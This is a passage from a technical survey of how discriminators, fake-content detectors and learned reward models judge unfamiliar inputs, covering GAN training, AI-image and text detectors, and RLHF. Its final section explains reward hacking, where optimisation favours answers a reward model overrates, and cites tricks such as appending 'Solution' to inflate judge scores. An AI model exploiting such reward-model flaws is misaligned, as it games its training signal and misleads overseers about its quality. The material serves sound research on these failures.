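The right-hand column of the table above shows a way to avoid this problem. If half of the fakes in training still come from the early generator, the optimal score for inputs near zero stays below 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.5, that discriminator would reject about 83% of the early generator's samples, the same share as one trained only against the early generator.

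Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks*, designed such a method to make training more stable, and called it the Chekhov GAN. They treat GAN training as a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which any fixed choice loses to some reply and the best strategy is a random mixture. In the practical version, each network trains against a queue of saved opponents:

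1. Save a copy of each network in a queue of K past versions.
2. Update the generator to fool the average discriminator in its queue, and the discriminator to recognize fakes from all the generators in its own.
3. Every m steps, replace the oldest copy in each queue with the current one. Increase m as training goes on, so that the copies cover a longer stretch of it.

Olsson and colleagues trained a separate Chekhov GAN on their toy Gaussian, using 10 past opponents chosen at random from the whole run instead of only its latest part. Its discriminators could still judge early generators' samples after iteration 8,000. When these discriminators rated the ordinary GAN's generators, the ratings matched the generators' true errors better than before.

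The added cost grows in proportion to K, though Grnarova and colleagues point out that the K calculations can run in parallel. Liang and colleagues avoid saving old networks by adding a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

(λ/2) × sum over weights of F × (weight − earlier weight)²

F measures how much each weight mattered for recognizing earlier fakes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The discriminator can still change, but mainly through weights that mattered little before. In a test on successive sets of digits, a penalty of this kind reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it. On the ring of clusters, it slowed training by 5% to 16%.

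Neither method prepares a discriminator for all kinds of fakes. The Chekhov discriminator successfully rated a different GAN's generators, but both GANs had the same architecture and were learning the same Gaussian, so their early mistakes were probably similar. Training a discriminator against a queue of past DCGANs would not expose it to images like those PixelCNN++ generates.

Olsson and colleagues also noticed the failure only because they expected early generators in a single training run to be worse than late ones. A discriminator that can't tell them apart therefore stands out in a plot of the match results. We have no such expectation to check against when we compare unrelated models.

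### Training a new classifier for each generator

Another solution is never to ask a discriminator about a generator it hasn't trained against. A classifier two-sample test does this by training a new discriminator for every generator under evaluation. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes this family of tests, which asks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. For a GAN, the procedure is:

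1. Set aside some real images before training the GAN.
2. Generate the same number of fakes with the finished generator.
3. Label and mix the two sets, then split the mixture into a training part and a test part.
4. Train a classifier on the training part and measure its accuracy on the test part.

If the real and generated distributions are identical, no classifier has an expected accuracy above 50%. On 10,000 test images, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52% would be strong evidence of a difference. Lower accuracy means a better generator, at least if the classifiers for all the generators are equally well trained.

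Step 1 addresses the memorization that BigGAN's discriminators showed. Step 3 ensures that the classifier is tested only on images from the two sources it was trained on. The procedure requires one training run per generator and a supply of real images kept out of the GAN's training.

Classifier tests also can't rank generators if they detect every generator's images with, say, 99% accuracy. When *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) applied several such tests to the pixels of DCGAN images, all of them distinguished real images from fake ones almost perfectly. This agrees with Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment with a newly trained discriminator. Classifying features from a pretrained network can hide some of the artifacts that reveal fakes and leave more room for scores to differ, but it brings back the dependence on pretrained features that tournaments were meant to avoid.

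One variant, which needs no training, gives each image the label (real or generated) of its nearest neighbor among the others and measures how often that label is correct. A perfect generator again gives an accuracy of about 50%. A generator that copies the real images exactly gives 0%, because every image's nearest neighbor is its copy in the opposite set. An accuracy far below 50% therefore reveals copying, which a tournament would reward because it judges each image separately.

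A newly trained discriminator can also be used to find what a generator leaves out. Grnarova and colleagues trained one against a finished generator of celebrity faces, gave it 50,000 held-out photographs, and counted each one it classified as fake as a kind of face the generator had missed. The count averaged 3,004 for an ordinary GAN and 1,407 for a Chekhov GAN with five past opponents, but the standard deviations were 4,154 and 1,848, so the difference is weak evidence. It is also doubtful that the count measures missed faces, because an optimal discriminator would score a photograph that the generator never imitates close to 1, meaning real. A trained discriminator is more likely to reject such a photograph because of overfitting, as happened with held-out photographs in BigGAN and StyleGAN2.

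### Filtering a generator's own samples

A discriminator can also stay with the generator it trained against and pick out its best images. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, generate many images and keep each one with probability

(density ratio of the image) / (highest density ratio of any image)

Rejection sampling keeps each generated image with a probability equal to its ratio of real to generated density, divided by the highest such ratio. For an optimal discriminator, this probability equals exp(logit − highest logit). If the highest ratio is 4, an image with a ratio of 3 is kept with probability 0.75 and one with a ratio of 1 with probability 0.25. The kept images then follow the real distribution exactly, provided that the generator can produce everything in it. Keeping every image above a fixed score would not match the real distribution,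 because it would remove too many of the kinds of image that the generator merely overproduces.

In practice, the discriminator isn't optimal and the highest ratio is unknown, so Azadi and colleagues estimated that ratio from 10,000 samples. On ImageNet, 98.9% of samples then had less than a one in 10,000 chance of being accepted. To keep enough images, they shifted the scores so that roughly the top fifth of each batch had a better than even chance of being accepted.

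Their GAN's discriminator hadn't been trained with the cross-entropy loss, so its output didn't estimate the density ratio. They added one layer to it and trained that layer on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. Filtering lowered FID from 14.79 to 13.57 (their abstract gives 13.75). It also raised the Inception Score, the ImageNet counterpart of the classifier score above, from 62.36 to 76.08. The images most likely to pass the filter looked much better than those least likely to.

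The discriminator scored only its own generator's images, so unfamiliar inputs weren't a problem. Azadi and colleagues suspect that it can tell good fakes from bad ones even when both have zero density under the real distribution. The ratio of real to generated density is zero for both, so any such ability must come from how the network generalizes. This ability is more plausible for images from the generator it trained with than for images from another generator.

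Rejection sampling can't rank two GANs, since each discriminator's scores apply only to its own generator. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that it also discards many samples and can't produce anything the generator doesn't already produce. The paper instead uses the discriminator's gradient to improve each image. This discards fewer images, but a modified image no longer comes from the generator, and the more it changes, the less it resembles the discriminator's training data. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) lists half a dozen methods that followed from rejection sampling and describes the sampling as requiring a lot of computation.

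Filtering samples with a discriminator doesn't always help, even when they resemble its training data. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) trained discriminators on the output of a fixed text generator and kept only the texts they scored as real. The results were no better than the generator could achieve without filtering, even with the best of 100 discriminators, although stricter filtering was meant to trade variety for quality. The paper advises against the method for text.

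### Discriminators in recent evaluations

In 2026, Li and colleagues still trained their one-step image generator against a discriminator but measured the generator's progress with FID. Ristori and colleagues did evaluate generators with classifiers, but trained a new classifier for each generator, as in a two-sample test.

Those classifiers did much worse on one another's generators than on their own. This evidence is more recent and much broader than the 2018 tournament, and it suggests the opposite. The comparison isn't exact, because each classifier trained against one finished generator, while a GAN discriminator trains against many versions of its generator and may learn to detect a wider range of flaws. A tournament among current generators would test whether that variety is enough for discriminators to judge one another's generators well.

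## Detectors of AI-generated content facing new generators

A detector trained on photographs and one generator's images is a discriminator trained against a fixed generator. As with a GAN discriminator, its training loss doesn't determine how it scores unfamiliar images, including those from generators released later. We need to count its errors on photographs and on fakes separately, because overall accuracy may not reveal that a detector gives every image the same label.

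### Real as the default

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) explains what happens when a new kind of generator appears. It starts with a detector that Wang and colleagues published in 2020. They took a ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained it further on 720,000 images. Half were photographs from 20 categories, and half came from ProGANs trained on the same categories.

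The detector recognized all of ProGAN's images in the test, and about 60% of the fakes from two other GANs, CycleGAN and GauGAN. On an equal mix of photographs and images from a latent diffusion model, it labeled nearly everything real, getting 99.6% of the photographs right but only 3% of the diffusion images. Its accuracy on this mix was therefore 51%, about what random guessing would give.

Ojha and colleagues call "real" a sink class, meaning that the detector assigns to it every image that lacks traces of the generator used in training. When they plotted the detector's internal features in two dimensions, ProGAN's images formed one tight cluster, while the diffusion images were mixed in with the photographs. They also averaged the fine detail of many images from each source and found a distinct repeating pattern in images from CycleGAN and StarGAN, but not in diffusion images or photographs.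 They infer that the detector learned to recognize patterns of this kind and learned little about photographs, because the patterns were enough to reduce the training error.

This evidence is indirect, since a two-dimensional plot can distort distances and the averages show only that the patterns exist, not that the detector relies on them. Another detector in the same study makes the explanation more convincing. It was trained on the frequency patterns of CycleGAN's images and caught every fake from CycleGAN and from StarGAN, whose pattern is similar. It caught at most 4% of the fakes from any other generator and classified 99.6% of photographs as real.

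Ojha and colleagues added latent diffusion images to the ResNet detector's ProGAN training data. The detector did well on images from those two generators but still did poorly on others, such as DALL-E mini, which builds an image piece by piece from a text prompt.

### Classifying with fixed features

Ojha and colleagues proposed to classify images using features that nobody had trained to separate real from fake. They took them from CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions, and left CLIP's weights unchanged. The simplest version has three steps:

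1. Run all the ProGAN fakes and training photographs through CLIP's image encoder and store the resulting features, 768 numbers per image.
2. Compute the same features for the image in question.
3. Find the stored images with the most similar features, and give the new image the label that most of them have.

The table compares this method, using nine neighbors, with the trained ResNet. Each figure is the percentage of images that the detector labeled correctly.

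| Source of the fakes | Photographs, ResNet | Fakes, ResNet | Photographs, CLIP neighbors | Fakes, CLIP neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (used in training) | 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 |
| CycleGAN | 98.6 | 62.9 | 87.2 | 99.8 |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6 | 3.1 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1 | 4.7 | 93.3 | 48.8 |
| DALL-E mini | 99.6 | 4.9 | 92.4 | 70.6 |

The fixed features greatly weakened the default to "real" but didn't remove it, since the method still missed half of the guided diffusion images. They also led to more false alarms on photographs.

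The improvement depended on keeping CLIP's features fixed. When Ojha and colleagues trained the whole CLIP network on the same task, it detected only 3.9% of the latent diffusion images. Detectors trained on diffusion images can also fail on images from other generators. A ResNet trained on latent diffusion images did poorly on GAN images, while a single layer trained on top of CLIP's fixed features worked well both from GAN to latent diffusion images and from latent diffusion to GAN images.

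A poorly placed cutoff between real and fake explains only part of the ResNet's failure. Ojha and colleagues gave the ResNet an unfair advantage by choosing the best cutoff for each test set. On latent diffusion images, its accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. It correctly identified 74.6% of the fakes but classified only 51.7% of the photographs as real, so lower accuracy on photographs offset most of the gain on fakes.

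### Newer detectors and newer generators

Later detectors do much better on the generators that Ojha and colleagues tested. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 97.3% on that benchmark for a detector trained only on ProGAN's images and matching photographs. However, those generators are now several years old, so success on them is weak evidence about current ones.

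*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares detectors on 33 generators. B-Free, a detector from 2025, scores 98.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 72.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5. Another detector, FOX, scores 99.7%, 76.3% and 72.9% on the same three generators, none of which were included in its training. Unseen generators therefore vary widely in difficulty, and a detector's average score on them depends heavily on which ones the benchmark includes.

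The same drop appears with scientific figures. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector trained on figures from Nano Banana, Google's image generator, was 97.57% accurate on that generator's figures and 28.40% accurate on GPT's. Training on both raised the best detector's average accuracy to 95.58%, but *SciFigDetect* cautions that this improvement applies only to generators seen in training.

A detector's accuracy can also fall because a new test set contains different photographs. *REALIS* (2026) rules this out by comparing all its generators with the same real images. It reports the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random photograph (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation). The average AUC was 0.86 on the main test set but about 0.75 on a separate group of generators, so the new fakes alone caused the drop.

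### Images collected in the wild

Benchmarks of images that people shared online are even harder for detectors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,975 images that users of social media and a fact-checking site flagged as possibly fake in 2024. Three published image detectors had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on the data their developers used, but only 0.52 to 0.56 on these images.

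For *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts for images with documented origins. They tested 24 detectors on 600 generated or edited images and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Another collection, Chameleon, contains real and generated images from the web, and the generated ones can fool people. *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains* (2025) reports errors on Chameleon by class.

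| Test set | Detector | Photographs labeled fake | Fakes labeled real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Ojha and colleagues' (CLIP features) | 99% | 0.1% |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | DistilDIRE | 83% | 13% |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | NPR | 22% | 71% |
| Chameleon | Ojha and colleagues' (CLIP features) | 2% | 96% |
| Chameleon | NPR | 2% | 90% |
| WildAIGC-Bench | Average of ten image-only detectors | 12% | 72% |
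| WildAIGC-Bench | FakeVLM | 50% | 34% |
| WildAIGC-Bench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2% | 40% |

Most of these detectors default to "real," but Ojha and colleagues' own detector labeled nearly every image in one collection fake and nearly every image in another real. The two collections differ in their photographs and their fakes, and the two research teams may have prepared the images differently, so we can't tell what caused the reversal. Still, the reversal shows that a detector's default can change with the kind of unfamiliar image. The detector's 63% accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024 is misleading because 61% of the images were fake and it labeled almost every image fake.

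Commercial detectors did better on Deepfake-Eval-2024, though none of those tested reached 90% accuracy. The strongest image detectors caught 71% to 79% of the fakes. Their reported precision implies that they flagged only about 1% to 4% of the real photographs as fake, so most of their errors were missed fakes.

Yu and colleagues also ran the ten image-only detectors on eight older benchmarks. Every detector caught a smaller share of fakes on WildAIGC-Bench than its average on the older benchmarks, with drops of 21 to 70 percentage points. Five of the ten classified photographs more accurately on WildAIGC-Bench, as we would expect if detectors label images "real" by default. One detector, PE-518, averaged 95% accuracy on the older benchmarks, with photographs and fakes weighted equally. It scored 61% on WildAIGC-Bench because it caught only 23% of the fakes, although it wrongly flagged just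 1.7% of the photographs.

A "real" verdict from such a detector is very weak evidence that an image is real. If 100 of 1,000 images were fake, PE-518 would catch about 23 of them and label the other 77 as real, along with about 885 of the 900 real photographs. About 8% of the images it labeled as real would be fake, compared with 10% of the original 1,000.

Some of these misses have causes other than a new generator. Some of the fakes are photographs in which someone changed a small area with AI, so most of the picture came from a camera. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of the edited images, and in 17 of these pairs most detectors accepted both versions. The generator behind many of the other images is unknown, so the results can't be split between seen and unseen generators.

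General-purpose AI models that process both text and images did better than the specialized detectors. On average, eight of them caught 52% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6% of the real photographs. These models can use knowledge of the event as well as the pixels. Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign burning partly because the sign had survived the fire. But Yu and colleagues warn that the models may have encountered some of the images before, which would make their results better than they would be on new fakes.

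### Text detectors and unfamiliar human writing

Text detectors often make the opposite error and label unfamiliar human writing as machine-made. *MAGE* (2023) tested this with human texts from ten sources, such as news stories, product reviews and scientific abstracts, and matching texts by 27 language models. The best detector was Longformer, a pretrained language model further trained on this task. To test it on new material, the researchers left one family of models or one source out of training at a time.

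| Test texts | Human texts labeled human | Machine texts labeled machine | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources and models | 82.8% | 98.3% | 0.99 |
| New family of models | 83.3% | 89.9% | 0.95 |
| New source of writing | 38.1% | 98.8% | 0.93 |

The detector missed somewhat more machine text when the text came from a new family of language models. A new kind of human writing was a much bigger problem, because the detector labeled 62% of it machine-made. Text detection doesn't always err toward mistaking human writing for machine text, however. When asked to judge the texts, ChatGPT correctly identified 97% of the human ones but only 12% of the machine ones.

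The best-known case of this error involves second-language writers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and on essays by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, adds that 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

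The study attributes this result to the TOEFL essays being more predictable. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it tends to be low for both machine-written text and essays with a limited vocabulary. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. The study also used ChatGPT to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the detectors then flagged more of them. This fits the explanation, but the detectors may have responded to ChatGPT's style as well as to the simpler words.

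Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, dispute that the finding applies generally. They measured entropy, the logarithm of perplexity:

entropy = −average of log P(token | preceding tokens)

A token is a word or part of a word, and P is the probability that a language model gives it. The English TOEFL essays had an average entropy of 2.50, equivalent to choosing among about 12 equally likely tokens at each step, and the American essays averaged 2.99, equivalent to about 20. In Czech, non-native writers averaged 3.48, higher than the 3.19 of native schoolchildren. Al Ali and colleagues explain that a limited vocabulary lowers entropy while grammatical errors raise it, and that errors matter more in Czech because its word forms are more complex.

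Tests of three kinds of Czech detector found no systematic bias against non-native writers. The simplest, which uses word frequencies, flagged 8.7% of non-native essays and 6.2% of native ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But it also flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its training texts were mostly news and magazines, with some fiction and other nonfiction, so academic abstracts were unfamiliar. Like typical image detectors, it also missed more output from a generator it hadn't trained on. It had trained on text from GPT-4o and missed 0.7% of new text from that model, but it missed 27% of the text from Llama 3.1.

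Other work questions whether language proficiency caused the original result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) notes that non-native writing may score higher because of its subject, academic field or the writer's habits, so it compares original and edited versions of the same texts. This objection applies to the 2023 comparison because Chinese students taking a test and American eighth-graders differ in much more than their first language. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. Turnitin was assessing its own product, but short texts do give any detector less evidence. The 2023 result is still good evidence that those seven detectors often misjudged those essays, but it doesn't establish that current detectors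 have the same bias or that it exists in other languages.

### What decides the direction

The loss allows a detector to call unfamiliar images either real or fake by default, and which it does can depend on the marks it has learned. As a simple model, suppose that every training fake has a grid pattern (g = 1), every training photograph has some trace of the camera (c = 1), and neither mark appears in the other class. The table gives the score for "real" from three detectors with different formulas for the logit.

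| Image | Logit 10(0.5 − g) | Logit 10(c − 0.5) | Logit 5(c − g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photograph (g = 0, c = 1) | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Training fake (g = 1, c = 0) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| New image with neither mark | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.5 |

When an image from a new generator has neither the marks of the fakes a detector was trained on nor the marks of real photographs, a detector that looks for the marks of fakes classifies it as real, while one that looks for the marks of photographs classifies it as fake. Detectors learn to look for whichever marks are easier to learn. Ojha and colleagues argue that one generator's traces are easier to learn than all the ways in which an image can be real, which would explain why detectors trained on a single generator usually classify such images as real.

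Adding more generators should weaken this tendency, because a single trace no longer identifies every fake. The text results partly support this. When *MAGE*'s machine texts came from one family of models, Longformer correctly classified 95% of human texts, but with all seven families it correctly classified 83%. Label imbalance could also contribute, since *MAGE* generated many machine texts for each human one. If the training set kept that imbalance, it would have pushed all scores toward "machine."

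The number of generators can't be the whole explanation, though. *SSAFE* (2026) trained an image detector with a frozen encoder separately on four datasets and tested each version on recent photographs and images from new generators.

| Training set | Generation methods in it | Photographs accepted | GPT-Image-1 fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGIBench | 2 | 65.6% | 72.7% |
| OpenFake | 35 | 29.7% | 100% |
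| Universal | 28 | 96.8% | 92.7% |
| Curated | 8 | 98.3% | 94.2% |

OpenFake and Universal contain similar numbers of generation methods, but one detector rejected most photographs and the other accepted nearly all of them. The training photographs plausibly explain the difference. If they are all of one type, a detector can learn a feature specific to that type and reject recent smartphone pictures that lack it.

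In *SimLBR*, Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues (2026) try to make "fake" the detector's default answer. They mix the features of a photograph with those of a fake, keeping at least half of the photograph's, and train the detector to call the mixture fake even when it is, for example, 80% photograph. The detector therefore has to draw a tight boundary around unaltered photographs. On Chameleon, they report gains of up to 25 percentage points in accuracy and 70 in the share of fakes caught.

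Their argument for this default is that generators change quickly while photographs stay much the same. The *SSAFE* results are a reason for caution, because recent photographs were different enough that a detector trained on one dataset wrongly flagged 70% of them as fake. A tight boundary around real photographs also makes a detector more likely to call unfamiliar ones fake, which may be worse than missing a fake if, for example, a newsroom discards genuine evidence.

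The cutoff also affects the direction of a detector's errors, and moving it can help if fakes still tend to score differently from real content. That was true of Longformer on new sources of writing, where its AUC was 0.93 even though it rejected most human texts. Adding 0.1% of the available data from the new source largely corrected the problem. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) takes a similar approach with images, adjusting a single number using 100 images from the test set. This approach requires labeled examples from the new generator, which may not exist when it first appears. Moving the cutoff also can't help a detector with an AUC near 0.5, like the three on Deepfake-Eval-2024, because no cutoff separates the two classes.

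*Déjà VAE* (2026) sets its detector's cutoffs using only real images, so it doesn't need new fakes. This lets a user choose how many photographs the detector will wrongly flag, if future photographs resemble the ones used to set the cutoffs. The method does not guarantee how many of a new generator's images the detector will catch.

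## Learned reward models under optimisation

Developers train another model to raise a reward model's scores, so those scores affect which outputs the reward model scores next. A detector's classifications affect which images it receives next only if someone is trying to evade it. Training against a reward model makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether they are good or the reward model has overrated them. Errors that are rare and average out to zero can therefore determine what the trained model produces.

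### Selecting by score

Suppose that a language model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. Most of the answers (99%) resemble the reward model's training data, and their scores equal their true quality, which follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% are unfamiliar. Their scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and are independent of their true quality, which also averages 0. The table shows what happens if we keep only the answers that score above a cutoff.

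| Cutoff | Answers kept | Unfamiliar share of those kept | Mean score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 2% | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 1 in 40 | 10% | 2.52 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 1 in 342 | 54% | 3.98 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,060 | 97% | 5.36 | 0.14 |

Half of the unfamiliar answers score below 0, so the reward model isn't biased toward them as a group. But the cutoff filters out the ones the model underrates, leaving those it overrates. Mean quality peaks at a cutoff a little above 2 and collapses at higher cutoffs, while the mean score keeps rising.

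The harm comes from the wide spread of scores on unfamiliar answers. If the standard deviation of those scores were 0.5, only about 1 in 70,000 of the answers above a cutoff of 2 would be unfamiliar. A network whose scores drift toward a constant on unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues found, would therefore be safer to optimise against than one whose scores keep growing, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem. However, Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift, and selecting for high scores would pick out those exceptions.

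Filtering leaves the language model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which the language model maximizes:

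average score − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this movement. The best distribution under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average of that factor is e^(s²/2β²), so unfamiliar answers gain far more than ordinary ones.

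| β | Unfamiliar share | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 97% | 0.04 |

The penalty helps, but a modest change in β is enough to make a useful model useless, and the score alone doesn't show whether a model is useful.

Researchers call this effect overoptimization or reward hacking. According to *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that true reward falls predictably as RLHF moves a language model away from its starting point. In *RLAC* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues cite the same work when they warn that a reward model is only as good as its coverage of the preference data and can mislead outside that data.

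### A discriminator's score as the reward

In generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, the reward comes directly from a discriminator. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, designed it for learning a task, such as controlling a simulated body, from recordings of an expert and no other feedback. Each recording lists the states the expert was in and the actions it took there. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes a loop of three steps:

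1. Let the learner act, and store the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's.
3. Update the learner by reinforcement learning, with a reward computed from the discriminator's score, such as −log(1 − D).

Here D is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that with an optimal discriminator this reward becomes

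log(1 + p_expert / p_learner)

where the two densities measure how often the expert and the learner visit the pair. A pair that the expert visits three times as often as the learner earns log 4 ≈ 1.39. One that only the learner visits earns 0.

For a pair that neither the learner nor the expert has visited, the ratio is 0/0 again. Wang and colleagues write that once the learner matches the expert exactly, the reward marks out the expert's support. The formula gives log 2 everywhere on that support, but the objective doesn't ensure a lower reward anywhere else. Later in the paper, they write that the quality of the reward outside the expert's support "can't be guaranteed."

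If the discriminator overrates an unvisited pair and the learner happens to try it, reinforcement learning makes the pair more common. The pair then appears in the learner's data, and the next discriminator update lowers its score. If the discriminator underrates the pair, reinforcement learning steers the learner away from it, and the error can persist indefinitely. Wang and colleagues describe the first case as a strength because the changing reward keeps driving the learner to explore.

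Most state-action pairs fall outside the expert's recordings. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL can work with as few as 200 expert transitions from four demonstrations, though the learner may need as many as 25 million of its own. Ho and Ermon point out that matching such a small sample exactly would forbid the learner from visiting any pair missing from the recordings. Their method, GAIL, therefore relaxes the match and relies on the discriminator to generalize sensibly from the recorded pairs to the missing ones.

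Wang and colleagues try to make the reward safer by multiplying the discriminator's score by a measure of familiarity. They take a network with fixed random weights and train a second network to reproduce its outputs, using only the expert's pairs. The second network should be accurate on similar pairs and inaccurate on others, so they compute

familiarity = exp(−σ × squared error)

with σ a constant. A pair with a discriminator score of 0.9 and a familiarity of 0.05 then earns only 0.045. They report better performance and more stable training than GAIL on simulated control tasks. The cost is that good behavior unlike the recordings earns almost nothing either, and they found that familiarity alone was a poor reward when the recordings were sparse.

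GAIL can also fail in familiar states. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the discriminator is exactly right but the reward is still misleading. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal.

| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of learner's moves | Optimal D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
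| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

If each later step counts 1% less than the one before, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so wandering near the expert's path carries no penalty and often increases the total reward. Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by also learning a reward for having finished.

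### What a comparison of two answers determines

Reward models for language usually learn from preferences. Given a prompt x, an answer y₁ that someone preferred and an answer y₂ that they rejected, the standard loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability. The scores enter only through their difference. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the best difference is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Scores of 0.69 and −0.69 achieve it, and so do 100.69 and 99.31.

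Suppose the same prompt has another answer, C, that nobody compared with anything. No term in the loss contains C's score, so the loss is the same whether that score is −50 or 50. If the network gives it 50, a language model trained on these scores that produces C even occasionally will learn to produce it more. The loss also contains no comparisons between answers to different prompts, so on its own it doesn't determine whether the best answer to one prompt should score above the worst answer to another.

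Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove a related result for a setting closer to a GAN. In their case, the preferred answer always comes from a teacher model and the rejected one from a student that is learning to imitate it. Let τ be the teacher's probability for each answer and q the student's. The best score is then

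r(x, y) = log(τ(y|x) / q(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. This is the same log density ratio as in a GAN, apart from the free constant. The theorem assumes that τ and q are positive for every answer. Without that assumption, we can find the gap in their proof's own terms. The loss weights each pair of answers i and j by τᵢqⱼ in one order and τⱼqᵢ in the other. If neither model can produce answer i, both weights are zero for every j, and its score is free.

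Language models normally give every token sequence some positive probability, so the condition formally holds. But an answer with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under both models will never appear in a training batch.

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction cancels the free constant, so the constant does no harm. But the division removes information about the size of an error. If seven of eight answers get the same score and the eighth scores higher by mistake, the eighth answer's standardized reward is about 2.65 whether the mistake was 0.1 or 10. Capping the reward model's scores would not have weakened the push toward that answer.

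A reward model differs from a GAN discriminator in several ways. Unlike the black rectangle, answer C has a correct score, because people could compare it with A and B. More labels could therefore correct the reward model's mistake. Optimization also differs because text consists of discrete tokens, so the slope of the score can't pass back to a language model as it does to a GAN's generator. The language model learns only from the scores of answers it has sampled, so it can't move toward an overrated answer that it never samples.

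Pretraining is probably the largest difference between reward models and GAN discriminators. A reward model usually starts from a language model trained on a vast amount of text, so it may give nonsense a low score even though no comparison required it to. The available results on how far this protects it are discouraging. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to search for poor, out-of-distribution answers with high scores, and it reliably found weaknesses even in Nemotron 340B RM, a very large reward model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* cites earlier findings that appending the word "Solution" or a single colon can raise the scores that language-model judges give, whatever the quality of the answer. It also reports that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently when the inputs change. The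 discriminators in Choi and colleagues' four GANs disagreed similarly, although each had also trained against a different generator.

### Frozen and retrained judges

In ordinary RLHF, developers freeze the reward model before training the language model on it, whereas a GAN's discriminator keeps updating. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by training a small student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone.

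The discriminator in their method starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a score. It learns with the pairwise loss to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt, and the student learns by GRPO to raise its own score. Training makes three passes through about 200,000 prompts. In the first pass, the student learns to reproduce GPT-5-Chat's answers while the discriminator warms up. In the other two, both networks keep updating.

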